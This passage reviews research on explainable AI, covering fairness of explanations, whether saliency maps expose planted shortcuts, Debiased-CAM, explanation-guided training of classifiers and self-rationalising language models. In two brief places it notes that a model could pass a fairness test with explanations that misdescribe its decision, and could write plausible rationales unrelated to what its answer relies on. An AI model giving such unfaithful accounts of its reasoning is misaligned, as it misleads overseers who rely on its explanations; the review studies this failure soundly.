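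Audits from 2025 and 2026 found that explanation quality can differ between groups, but they reached different conclusions about the cause. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) tested six explanation methods on five language models, using seven measures of quality, and found that every method could show significant gender gaps on every measure. The gaps persisted when the models learned only from unbiased data, so the paper attributes them mainly to the explanation methods.

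*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examined explanations that a language model writes as prose, and traced the gaps in faithfulness between groups to the data. The language model made errors on certain feature values regardless of who the person was, but those values were more common in some groups. If it often misreported part-time hours, for instance, and more women than men worked part time, women would receive less faithful explanations. Gaps in tone and in which features the text mentioned, however, arose mainly because the language model wrote differently when it knew a person's group.

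These results are compatible because the two audits studied different kinds of explanation and used different measures. *GESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) compares how stable explanations are across groups. It reports that training a model for this stability, as well as for accuracy and fair outcomes, improved its usefulness and fairness. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes asking a model to justify the opposite decision and measuring how much the text changes. A model could pass that test by writing two very different explanations that both misdescribe how it made the decision.

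Some apparent gaps between groups come from the scoring. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) compares saliency maps of mammograms with radiologists' outlines of lesions. One common score is the share of the map's attribution that falls inside the outline. A map that spreads attribution evenly, and so contains no information, scores 0.04 if the lesion covers 4% of the image and 0.01 if it covers 1%. If one group of patients tends to have smaller lesions, its maps will score worse even if the method works the same way for everyone. Auditors therefore have to subtract the chance level and compare lesions of similar size before concluding that the method causes the gap.

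### Whether explanations reveal an unsuspected shortcut

Ordinary accuracy tests often miss shortcuts because the test data contain the same ones as the training data, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out. Engineers therefore hope explanations will reveal these shortcuts.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in training data to test whether explanations can reveal shortcuts the user doesn't know about. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut only if adding it to other images made the network assign more than 85% of them to that class.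 For the "normal" comparison networks, the figure was below 10%.

They tested three kinds of explanation:

- Four attribution methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient.
- TCAV, which measures how strongly the output depends on a concept that the user defines with example images.
- Influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a prediction.

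The researchers scored how similar two attribution maps looked, with 1 meaning identical. On hand X-rays that showed the tag, maps of the network that relied on it scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that highlights only the tag, so an engineer who already suspected the tag could confirm that the network used it. But maps of the normal network, which ignored the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same ideal, so an engineer could also wrongly conclude that this network used the tag. Neither the attributions nor TCAV reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers looked for it.

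Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' maps on images without the tag, to represent an engineer who suspects nothing. The similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for Guided Backprop, and they conclude that the maps give no warning. But by their own rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, so most of the maps did change. The engineer can't use the change because she has no normal network to compare with. The test is also rather strict, since someone browsing real hospital scans would come across some tags by accident.

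In their user study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. About half had trained a machine learning model. Among those not warned about shortcuts, the median rating for a faulty model was 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one. The explanations may have caused some doubt but did not lead people to reject the model. Among those who knew about the possible shortcuts, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median of 2.

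Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute the measurements. They found that heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the test for known shortcuts, where a perfect explainer scored 1. Their alternative replaces the human reader with a classifier that receives one explanation and predicts whether the model being explained uses a shortcut. For each shortcut, they trained 100 models that used it and 100 that did not, and held back 30 of each for testing.

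On pictures of simple 3D shapes, the classifier was right at least 98.7% of the time using only Integrated Gradients maps. It even succeeded on images from unrelated classes that did not contain the shortcut, where a person would see nothing unusual. On a second set of simple shapes, its accuracy was 72% to 83%. Cardozo and colleagues therefore show that the maps contain information about shortcuts, though Adebayo and colleagues show that people do not find it unaided. However, the classifier had learned from 140 models labelled for the same shortcut, which an engineer with one suspect model does not have.

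Newer tests try to list suspected shortcuts automatically. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) looks for sounds that recur in the explanations of many recordings. The study planted five misleading sounds, and the models learned four of them as shortcuts. The method clearly named three of the four and described the other, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms, but the test was small and used planted sounds.

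For text, *UNMASK* (2026) checks each suspected cue on examples where it points to the wrong label. For the scan classifier, this would mean comparing the false alarm rate for healthy patients whose scans have the token with the rate for those whose scans don't. A higher rate with the token is suspicious but not conclusive, because the two sets of scans may differ in other ways. UNMASK therefore uses this step only to choose which cues to put through a more demanding test on altered examples.

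Researchers have also looked inside networks with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many separate features. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reviews this work and finds that the method is promising when the shortcut is simple but often fails on data unlike the training data.

### Saliency maps of blurred and discoloured images

Image quality can also change an explanation. Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2020) found in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* that Grad-CAM maps drift as an image becomes more blurred. In one photograph of a man with a fish, the map for the label "fish" moved from the fish to the man. Training the network on blurred images improved its predictions but left the maps distorted, because the training did not reward better maps.

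Debiased-CAM adds such a reward in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on clean images and save its Grad-CAM maps.
2. Make blurred copies of the images.
3. Train a second network to label the blurred copies and to produce the map that the first network gave for the clean version.

If $L_y$ is the prediction error and $L_M$ the average squared difference between the two maps, the second network minimises

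$$L = L_y + \omega_M L_M$$

where $\omega_M$ sets the weight of the map. The second network's map is still a real Grad-CAM map, computed from its own activity, so training has to change the network itself in order to change the map. A further version also estimates how blurred the image is, which lets one network handle many levels of blur.

Zhang and colleagues ran five simulations, covering blurred objects, blurred photographs from wearable cameras, captions for blurred images, shifted colours, and outdoor scenes that darken from day to night. They scored each map by its correlation with the map for the clean image. On the wearable-camera photographs, Debiased-CAM raised the correlation by up to 229% over the ordinary network, while ordinary retraining on blurred images raised it by less than 44%. Debiased-CAM also improved the predictions. Colour shifts distorted the maps less than blur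 did, and the correlation stayed low for every network in the captioning simulation.

In the first user study, 32 people marked the important parts of 10 clear photographs and then rated maps of versions with varying blur. On blurred images, the ordinary network's maps matched people's marks 21% to 44% as well as the clean-image maps did, while Debiased-CAM's maps matched them 69% to 79% as well. In the second study, 155 people tried to identify what a photograph showed. With weak blur, Debiased-CAM reduced their error rate from 18.2% to 9.5%, with standard errors of about three percentage points each. With strong blur, it did not make them more accurate, but they rated its maps as more helpful.

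These studies show that the corrected maps help people recognise blurred objects, which is a different task from finding faults in a model. Zhang and colleagues call similarity to the clean-image map "faithfulness", but they acknowledge that the distorted maps accurately reflect what the ordinary network used. The method assumes that the clean-image map is correct. If the scan classifier relied on the token in clear scans, Debiased-CAM would train the second network to highlight the token in blurred scans too.

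### How the choice of reference changes the ranking

Every test above compares explanations with a stand-in for the truth, such as the black box's decisions, a planted shortcut, a clean-image map or a radiologist's outline. The choice of stand-in can determine which method scores best. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) found that LIME imitated models better than a more constrained method, on average across all inputs near the one being explained. But readers apply an explanation to the cases it describes, such as applicants who share the two features it lists, and LIME was less reliable on those cases. Letting LIME list more features did not fix this.

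*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) reports similar reversals. LIME scored much better than SHAP on a test of how much explanations change when the input changes slightly, with an average change of 0.181 against 1.362 in one band of correctly classified cases. But on a test of faithfulness, LIME was the least consistent of the three methods compared. The paper also warns that a method may score well simply because it and the test alter inputs in similar ways.

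The same test can give different results at different settings. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026), the fidelity scores for a neural network were 0.984 for LIME and 0.839 for SHAP when the test removed three features, but 0.734 and 0.735 when it removed 82. A steady score can also hide changes in the explanations. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) grouped numbers such as age into ranges and found that LIME's attributions changed while its measured fit to the model stayed almost constant.

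Human annotations avoid some of these problems but can also be biased. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined a widely used set of skin photographs in which annotators had marked features such as redness. For the same disease, their odds of marking redness were 0.17 times as high on dark skin as on light skin. If they marked it in half the photographs of light skin, they would mark it in only about 15% of those of dark skin. A concept model trained on these labels repeated the pattern on new photographs. An audit that scored the model's explanations against the same labels would count an explanation as correct even where both the annotators and the model had missed the redness.

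## Training classifiers to match human explanations

Explanation-guided training uses human rationales as training data, for example to make the scan classifier ignore the hospital's token. Experiments since 2017 have repeatedly shown that this training can make a model's explanations look better, but it has been much harder to show that the model then relies on different evidence.

### How the two losses trade off

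The training minimises a sum of two terms:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda L_{\text{expl}}$$

The classification loss $L_{\text{class}}$ measures how wrong the predictions are. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The explanation loss $L_{\text{expl}}$ measures how far the model's attribution differs from the human rationale. Some versions penalise only attribution outside the area that people marked, while others require the whole attribution map to resemble the marked area. The attribution method must be fast enough to run throughout training. It must also be differentiable, so that the training procedure can calculate how each parameter affects the map.

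The number $\lambda$ sets how much classification loss is worth accepting to reduce the explanation loss by one unit. Suppose training could arrive at any of three scan classifiers, with these invented losses:

| Classifier | Classification loss | Explanation loss | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the token | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 4.10 |
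| Relies on the lungs | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Gives every scan a 50% chance of pneumonia | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The classifier with the lowest total loss relies on the token when $\lambda$ is 0.1 and on the lungs when $\lambda$ is 1. When $\lambda$ is 10, it is a useless classifier that gives the same output for every input, so its attributions are zero and incur no penalty.

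A fourth classifier might rely on the token but have a flattened response to it, like the steep curve in the formal results. If its losses were 0.10 and 0.01, it would beat the other three at all three values of $\lambda$. Adjusting $\lambda$ therefore doesn't guarantee that training will remove the shortcut.

### The first experiments

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced the explanation loss in the form that most later work builds on. Researchers had already used human rationales to train simpler text classifiers, and Drucker and LeCun had penalised a network's gradients everywhere in 1992. Ross and colleagues penalised them only where a person had marked the input as irrelevant. Let $A_{nd}$ be 1 if feature $d$ of example $n$ is irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat y_{nk}$ be the probability that the model gives to class $k$. Their explanation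 loss is

$$L_{\text{expl}} = \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\right)^2$$

The derivative is the rate at which the summed log probabilities change with the feature. Like the raw score in the formal results, the logarithm avoids only the flattening that occurs in the last step. The loss does not constrain the derivatives for relevant features, because even a relevant feature should have a small derivative when the model is far from changing its decision, and nobody knows in advance how large the derivative should be.

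Ross and colleagues trained an ordinary network on pictures of handwritten digits, and it classified 96% of new digits correctly. They then added a small grey square to a random corner of each picture. The shade of grey depended on the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. The network trained on these pictures scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test. Penalising the gradient inside the squares brought its test accuracy back to the level it reached without squares.

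In another experiment, each record combined measurements of a flower with measurements of an unrelated tumour, and both predicted the label. Removing the flower measurements from the test data cut the network's accuracy from 92% to 81%. After training with a penalty for relying on those measurements, the network did almost equally well with and without them.

Engineers usually choose settings such as $\lambda$ by checking accuracy on held-out data. This method fails here if the held-out data contain the same shortcut, because the classifier that relies on the token will score best. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda$ until the two terms are about the same size. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but much larger values reduced the network to guessing.

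These experiments tested the method under favourable conditions. The researchers had planted the shortcut themselves, so they could mark it exactly, and it never overlapped with the evidence the classifier was meant to use.

### Better-placed attributions without better predictions

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), Viviano, Simpson and colleagues trained networks to ignore irrelevant areas of chest X-rays, expecting this to improve both the networks' attributions and their accuracy on new data.

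In the first task, networks had to detect an enlarged heart. The scans came from two collections, and 90% of the sick patients in the training data came from one of them. The test data reversed this proportion. The rationale was a circle that excluded the edges of the scan, where differences between the hospitals were visible. In the second task, networks had to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. The rationales were boxes that experts had drawn around the diseased areas.

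The table covers four ways of using the rationales. GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores outside the marked area. ActDiff shuffles the pixels outside that area and penalises any difference in the network's internal activity between the shuffled and original scans. "Shuffled scans" means ordinary training on scans shuffled this way. The overlap scores compare the plain-gradient map with the rationale.

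| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Penalty from Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Shuffled scans | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

The ordinary pneumonia network did much worse than guessing because the direction of the X-rays indicated the wrong answer in the test data. ActDiff raised its AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, but the overlap fell slightly. GradMask produced the best overlap, but its AUC was no better than chance. For enlarged hearts, shuffled scans gave the highest AUC but did not improve the overlap.

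Viviano and colleagues also built an artificial task in which the shortcut was a box in the corner of the picture. On this task, networks with better overlap predicted better. They found no such relationship across the ten training runs per method on either X-ray task.

The study suggests two explanations. A convolutional network applies the same filters to every part of an image, so a filter learned inside the marked area can also respond to something outside it. The shortcut may also lie partly inside the marked area, because the direction of the X-rays changes how the lungs themselves look, and a box around diseased lung does not exclude that change. The study used small datasets and an almost complete reversal of the shortcut, so the relationship could be stronger under milder conditions.

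### Guiding one attribution method while the others stay put

If guidance changes which evidence a network uses, attribution methods not used in training should also show the change. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) tested this in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* with a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They trained it on 6,920 sentences, each with a rationale (the words that justify the label) generated by an existing heuristic.

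Their plausibility score is the percent chance that a random word from the rationale receives a higher attribution than a random word outside it. Attributions unrelated to the rationale would score 50. The model has many layers of attention, and the weights in each layer determine how much each position in the text draws on every other position. In the main experiment, the explanation loss compared the rationale with the model's top-layer attention.

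Guidance raised the plausibility score of top-layer attention from 35.6 to 78.6. The score for DecompX, a method that traces each word's contribution through the whole network, went from 58.5 to 58.4 in the version that includes the final classification step. The score for ALTI, a similar method, rose from 59.0 to 64.5. Top-layer attention, the explanation used in training, suggested that the model had learned to rely on the right words, but the other methods showed little change.

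The difference between local and global attribution explains how this can happen. A local method examines a single layer, but by the top layer each position already contains information from other words. Suppose the final step attends only to the position of "wonderful", but in an earlier layer that position attended only to the director's name. Top-layer attention would give "wonderful" the full score, although the prediction may depend on the director's name.

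A global method traces information back to the original words. Attention rollout does this by combining attention weights across all layers. In each layer, it counts half of a position's content as its own and half as coming from the positions it attended to. In a two-layer version of the example, rollout would split the score equally between "wonderful" and the director's name. Training can lower a local explanation loss by changing only the top layer, but to lower a global one it has to change how information moves through the network.

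Guiding the model with rollout in the usual joint training barely raised even rollout's own plausibility, from 27.9 to 28.7. Ferreira and colleagues had chosen $\lambda$ by classification loss, as engineers normally do, and this left the explanation loss far above the lowest value it could reach. When they tried values of $\lambda$ up to 100, the explanation loss fell to that level, but the classification loss rose, more steeply for rollout than for top-layer attention.

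They then replaced the weighted sum with a constraint:

$$\min L_{\text{class}} \quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{expl}} \leq b$$

They set $b$ close to the lowest explanation loss they could reach by training on that loss alone. The model therefore has to match the rationales closely and can only reduce its classification errors within that limit. The table shows the plausibility of each kind of attribution after training.

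| Attribution | No guidance | Attention, joint | Attention, constrained | Rollout, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 87.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 28.2 | 89.1 |
| Input times gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 68.3 | 87.9 |
| DecompX, with final step | 58.5 | 58.4 | 57.6 | 76.9 |
| DecompX, without final step | 57.5 | 57.8 | 56.8 | 81.3 |

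Only the constrained global version moved every kind of attribution, but it lowered the classifier's F1 score from 94.4 to 91.1 on test sentences from the same dataset. On four other collections of reviews, which covered films, businesses and products, the score fell by about 1.5 to 2.5 points. Constraining a different global method, which multiplies each input by its gradient, reduced F1 more. On one collection of long film reviews, the score fell from 91.0 to an average of 75.8 and varied widely between runs.

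Joint guidance of top-layer attention, by contrast, slightly improved the average score on all four outside collections, for example from 91.0 to 93.1 on the long film reviews. Much of the gain came from avoiding the occasional run that generalised badly. So the improvement apparently didn't come from making the model rely more on the words in the rationale.

That conclusion depends on whether the other attribution methods are faithful. Ferreira and colleagues tested their faithfulness by keeping or removing the highest-scoring words, and DecompX and ALTI did best. But the study covers one model and one task and measures reliance only through attributions.

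### Changing the image instead of the explanation

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, directly measured networks' reliance on shortcuts. They pasted pictures of clothing onto unrelated photographs and had networks identify the garment. Because they built the images, they could show a network either the garment or the shortcut without the other.

The researchers planted three kinds of shortcut in the images: a coloured patch in the top left corner, a type of background, and a colour cast over the whole image. Each matched the garment's class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, compared with the 10% expected by chance with ten classes. They trained a convolutional network, ResNet18, from scratch and also used a vision transformer that had already learned from a large collection of photographs.

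The rationale was the outline of the garment. They took four objectives for using it from Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, and added each one to the classification loss separately:

- **Sufficiency** trains the network to identify the garment after a uniform fill has replaced everything else.
- **Uncertainty** trains it to give every class the same probability when a disc covers the garment.
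- **Invariance** penalises any attribution outside the garment.
- **Alignment** penalises differences between the whole attribution map and the outline.

Sufficiency and uncertainty change the images the network learns from. Invariance and alignment instead constrain the explanation, which in this study was the plain gradient.

Dembinsky and colleagues measured accuracy on images in which the shortcut was random. They measured reliance by subtracting accuracy on the shortcut alone from accuracy on the garment alone. Plausibility was the share of attribution inside the outline. To measure faithfulness, they deleted pixels from highest to lowest attribution, then in the opposite order, and recorded how long the network's original prediction lasted each time. If a map is faithful, the prediction should change early in the first case and late in the second.

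Sufficiency improved accuracy most clearly, by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. It also made the classifiers rely more on the garment, mainly for patches and for backgrounds that strongly predicted the class. Invariance and alignment improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average, but raised plausibility by up to 14 points. Plausibility rose most for maps made with gradients, while the gains for occlusion, LIME and SHAP were smaller and less consistent. As with Ferreira and colleagues' text classifier, the kind of explanation used in training improved more than other kinds.

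The accuracy figures are close to a best case because Dembinsky and colleagues chose $\lambda$ for each objective by its accuracy on the test images with random shortcuts. An engineer who doesn't know about the shortcut would not have those images. The benefits of the four objectives did not reliably add up when all four were combined, although the researchers reused the individual values of $\lambda$ without tuning the combination. The transformer results supported the same broad conclusions, but the transformer had less room for improvement because it started from a higher level.

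#### Why colour casts resisted correction

An outline around the garment separates the evidence from a shortcut such as a corner patch, but it can't separate the evidence from a colour cast, which tints every pixel. When sufficiency removes the background, the tint on the garment still matches the correct label, so the network can keep using it. Invariance doesn't prevent this either. A network that uses the tint on the garment puts all its attribution inside the outline.

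#### Why faithfulness followed neither accuracy nor plausibility

Suppose a network relies heavily on the patch and its map highlights the patch. The map is very faithful, since deleting those few pixels changes the prediction. If guidance then makes the network rely partly on the garment and partly on the patch, while its map moves almost entirely to the garment, accuracy and plausibility both improve. But the faithfulness score falls, because the prediction may stay the same when the highlighted garment is deleted and the patch remains.

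When the patch matched the class 95% of the time, accuracy, reliance on the garment and plausibility all improved with the combined objective, but faithfulness fell across the explanation methods. Dembinsky and colleagues think the explanation moved further towards the garment than the network's behaviour did. When backgrounds matched 95% of the time, sufficiency also raised accuracy, but faithfulness fell for all six attribution methods tested.

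Invariance and alignment sometimes made gradient maps more faithful, but they improved plausibility more reliably. For ResNet18, many faithfulness scores were already high before guidance, which left little room for improvement.

### Evidence that guidance can work

Ying and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion when they combined the objectives to train models that answer questions about images. Their method improved accuracy by up to 4.7 points on data whose distribution of answers differed from that of the training data. These gains did not occur in a control that replaced the human marks with random ones. Shrestha and colleagues had earlier found that similar methods still improved accuracy with random marks. A penalty on gradients can make a network smoother and more accurate wherever it is applied, so a gain alone does not show that the network learned anything from people.

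Their models were also more accurate on examples whose explanations were both plausible and faithful, but not on those whose explanations were plausible but unfaithful. This supports the idea behind explanation-guided training, but the benefit depends on faithfulness, which the training does not reliably produce. The image format may also have helped. The models received each image as a set of separate boxes around objects, so the researchers could remove an irrelevant object completely by replacing its box.

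Graph networks, which classify structures made of connected nodes, show some of the largest gains. In *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) attached one of two small patterns to each of 1,000 random graphs and trained networks to tell which pattern was present. In the training graphs, one pattern always came with a purple node and the other with a cyan node. The test graphs had neither node.

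Their explanation loss divides the squared gradients on irrelevant nodes by the squared gradients on all nodes:

$$L_{\text{expl}} = \frac{\sum_j (1-e_j)\,s_j^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

Here $s_j$ is the gradient for node $j$, and $e_j$ is 1 if the node belongs to the pattern and 0 otherwise. A network can satisfy the loss of Ross and colleagues by shrinking its gradients everywhere. The division closes this loophole, because the ratio stays the same if every gradient falls by half.

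| Network | Patterns, no guidance | Patterns, guided | Digits, no guidance | Digits, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 60.4 | 71.2 | 26.3 | 30.6 |
| GIN | 52.9 | 74.2 | 0.2 | 33.4 |
| GraphSAGE | 56.8 | 70.5 | 31.5 | 30.7 |
| GAT | 50.9 | 74.3 | 22.6 | 25.3 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers on test graphs without the training shortcut, averaged over five runs. All four networks started near or slightly above the 50% that guessing would give on the patterns, and all improved with guidance. But the guided results varied widely, with standard deviations of about 18 to 21 points. That much spread around an average near 74% suggests that guidance solved the problem in some runs and barely helped in others.

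The second task used handwritten digits turned into graphs, with a few coloured nodes as the shortcut. Guidance helped three of the four networks, though the gain for GAT was well within the spread between runs. GIN's accuracy rose from 0.2% to 33.4%. Guessing among ten digits would give 10%, so without guidance the colours in the test graphs seem to have led GIN to a wrong digit almost every time. Younesian and colleagues did not stop training early, because early stopping can keep a network from relying fully on a shortcut. With early stopping, the networks would probably start from a better result and gain less from guidance.

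They also tested supplying rationales for fewer than 20% of the training graphs. Accuracy on the patterns ranged from 50% to 73%, depending on the network and how they selected the graphs. These results are not directly comparable with those in the table because the training graphs contained up to 25 coloured nodes instead of one.

The rationale can come from a physical theory instead of a person. Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025), in *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, trained a network to find the tip of a crack in stressed metal from a map of how far each point on the surface has moved. The explanation maps of an ordinary network tended to highlight the crack's path behind the tip, where the measurements often contain errors. Fracture physics predicts a characteristic stress field around the tip, and earlier work had found that a network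 whose explanation maps resembled this field performed better on new experiments.

Talies and colleagues fitted the physical formula to each measured surface and used the areas of high stress as the rationale. They report that this guidance improved generalisation and made the explanations more faithful. They measured generalisation as the share of cases in which the network marked exactly one connected patch as the tip. This check is useful, but a single patch in the wrong place would also pass.

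### The conditions for success

Guidance helps most when a model relies on a strong shortcut that will fail in use. In Dembinsky and colleagues' study, it brought no notable improvement on images without a planted shortcut. Guidance can also make a model worse. When Viviano and colleagues removed the link between hospital and disease, ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.93 for enlarged hearts and GradMask reached 0.94, but ActDiff reached only 0.63. Accuracy may also fall on test data that contain the same shortcut as the training data. That loss would be expected, because the model has given up a cue that still works there.

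The rationale must also separate the shortcut from the proper evidence, as it did for the grey squares, the corner patches and the coloured nodes. It would do so for a hospital token in the corner of a scan, but not for a difference in brightness between two hospitals' machines.

A good rationale helps only if training on it changes the computation behind the prediction. The most direct method is to remove the irrelevant part of the input, since a network can't learn from what is absent. The network must still generalise to complete scans, however. Penalising a global attribution also affects the computation more than penalising a local one, but Ferreira and colleagues found that it reduces accuracy.

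The value of $\lambda$ does not transfer between studies, because it depends on the scale of the explanation loss. Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000, Talies and colleagues used 2, and Younesian and colleagues used values from 1 to about 72. Values between 0.5 and 3 worked for the crack detector, but larger ones damaged its predictions within a few passes through the data, and the network rarely recovered.

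The best order of training is also unsettled. Talies and colleagues trained without the penalty for 30 passes so that it would have meaningful explanations to correct. Younesian and colleagues got better results by beginning with the explanation loss alone. Using the explanation loss early may stop a network from learning a very easy shortcut, but neither study compared the two orders across different tasks.

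An engineer can check whether the guidance worked by adding or removing the token and running the scan classifier again. If the scores still change, the guidance has failed, even if the maps look sensible. Accuracy on ordinary test data and plausibility are poor substitutes for this test. Ferreira and colleagues found that neither predicted which of their models would do well on new collections of reviews. Ying and colleagues tested several measures designed to show whether a model is right for the right reasons, and none predicted accuracy on changed data better than ordinary accuracy did.

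### Incomplete and wrong rationales

Everything so far assumes the rationale is correct, but a rationale may omit valid evidence, include the shortcut, or mark the wrong place.

Ross and colleagues tested how marking parts of an image as irrelevant affected training, using tiny images from two classes. In one class, the four corners matched and three pixels in the top row all differed from one another. In the other class, neither was true. Either rule was enough to classify an image, but networks normally learned the corner rule. When the researchers marked everything except the corners as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without marks. Marking everything except the three top-row pixels as irrelevant also helped.

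Marking only the corners as irrelevant had the opposite effect, reducing accuracy until the training set was large enough for the network to learn the harder rule. The corners were valid evidence, so this is what happens when an annotator rejects a valid reason. If a radiologist outlines only the hazy part of a lung and overlooks fluid beside it, the explanation loss will penalise the model for using the fluid. Ross and colleagues chose to penalise marked features rather than delete them because human marks may be imprecise, and the model can still use a penalised feature if the data support it strongly enough.

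An outline that is too large can instead include the shortcut. A chest drain lies inside the chest, so an outline around a collapsed lung may well include it. Sufficiency would then train the network on images that still contain the drain, and invariance would not penalise attribution to it. With the colour cast, even a perfect outline of the garment contains the shortcut.

Talies and colleagues also trained their crack detector to produce explanation maps that matched deliberately misleading targets. One target was a small square in the bottom right corner, and another was a pair of corners that faded towards the middle. The maps moved towards these targets without making the predictions worse, although the match was less close than with the physical stress field. Because a network can predict well while its map highlights an area chosen for having little to do with the answer, a map's move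 to a sensible area is weak evidence that the predictions now have a sensible basis.

Systematic human errors are harder to recognise as bad data than random or misleading marks. The annotators who marked redness less often on dark skin left valid evidence unmarked more often for those patients. An explanation loss built on their marks would penalise a model for using redness on dark skin while allowing it on light skin. The model could then match the annotators' rationales almost perfectly and still perform worse for patients with dark skin. None of these training experiments varied the quality of rationales in this way. Most took their marks from the design of the dataset, a heuristic or a physical formula, so they also provide little evidence about feedback from real users, who may misread the explanation they are correcting.

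## Training language models on explanations

The rationales in the classifier experiments marked regions of an image or words in a sentence, but language models can also learn from explanations in prose. Developers may train a model to write an explanation along with each answer (self-rationalisation), train a small model on reasoning traces from a larger one, or train a model to produce explanations that a judge scores highly. All three methods can change the explanation without changing what the answer depends on, much as guided classifiers often produced better-looking maps without relying on better evidence.

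Self-rationalisation and imitation of traces use the same training objective. If $x$ is the question and $w_1,\dots,w_T$ are the words of the explanation and answer, the model minimises

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid x, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability it gives to each next word. This sum has no term for whether the answer depends on the explanation. A language model that did the scan classifier's job could reach a low loss by taking the diagnosis from the hospital's token and, separately, learning what radiologists usually write about that diagnosis.

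### Models that explain their own answers

In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) asked whether writing explanations makes a model rely less on shortcuts. (This is a different Ross from the one who introduced the explanation loss.) They trained more than 700 models with 140 to 774 million parameters each, which is small by current standards.

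One task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "The family is sitting down for dinner" contradicts a sentence about a couple playing in the tide with their son, and the human explanation is that the family can't do both at once. The models wrote the label before the explanation, so they had no explanation to use when choosing the label. Explanations could help only by changing the models' parameters during training.

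The training data for this task contain thousands of shortcuts. Words such as "nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" tend to appear in contradictions, and a second sentence that repeats most of the first one's words usually follows from it. The researchers sorted test questions into an easy set, where such cues indicate the right label, and a hard set, where they indicate the wrong one. A model that relies on the cues will do much better on the easy set. The table gives results for the larger of two versions of BART, an early language model from Facebook, after training on 1,000 examples. For the last column, the researchers shuffled the explanations so that each was paired with a different question.

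| Test | Accuracy without explanations | Change with explanations | Change with shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 84.6 | +1.1 | −0.6 |
| Questions edited to change the label | 71.2 | +1.8 | −2.1 |
| Hard set | 73.8 | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| Gap between easy and hard sets | 14.7 | −2.0 | +4.2 |

The gains are small, and the change in the last row is about the size of its standard error. But the shuffled explanations made most results worse, so their content mattered. This differs from the image models whose accuracy improved even when the human marks were random.

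The benefit did not hold with larger training sets. With up to 100,000 examples, explanations made the smaller BART model and both GPT-2 models rely more on shortcuts by several measures, but did not do so for the larger BART model. Two versions of T5, a language model from Google, gave mixed results at every training set size. Within each model family, explanations generally helped the larger model more or hurt it less.

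On the other task, multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, few of the improvements were clearly larger than chance variation. The type of explanation also mattered. The larger BART model scored 48.3% without explanations. Explanations of why the right answer is right raised its score by 2.2 points, while explanations of why the other answers are wrong lowered it by 4.1 points. Shortening the second type to the length of the first did not remove the loss. Ross and colleagues suggest that a useful explanation may need to stay close to the topic of the correct answer. They did not test this separately, and they do not know why more data reversed the effect.

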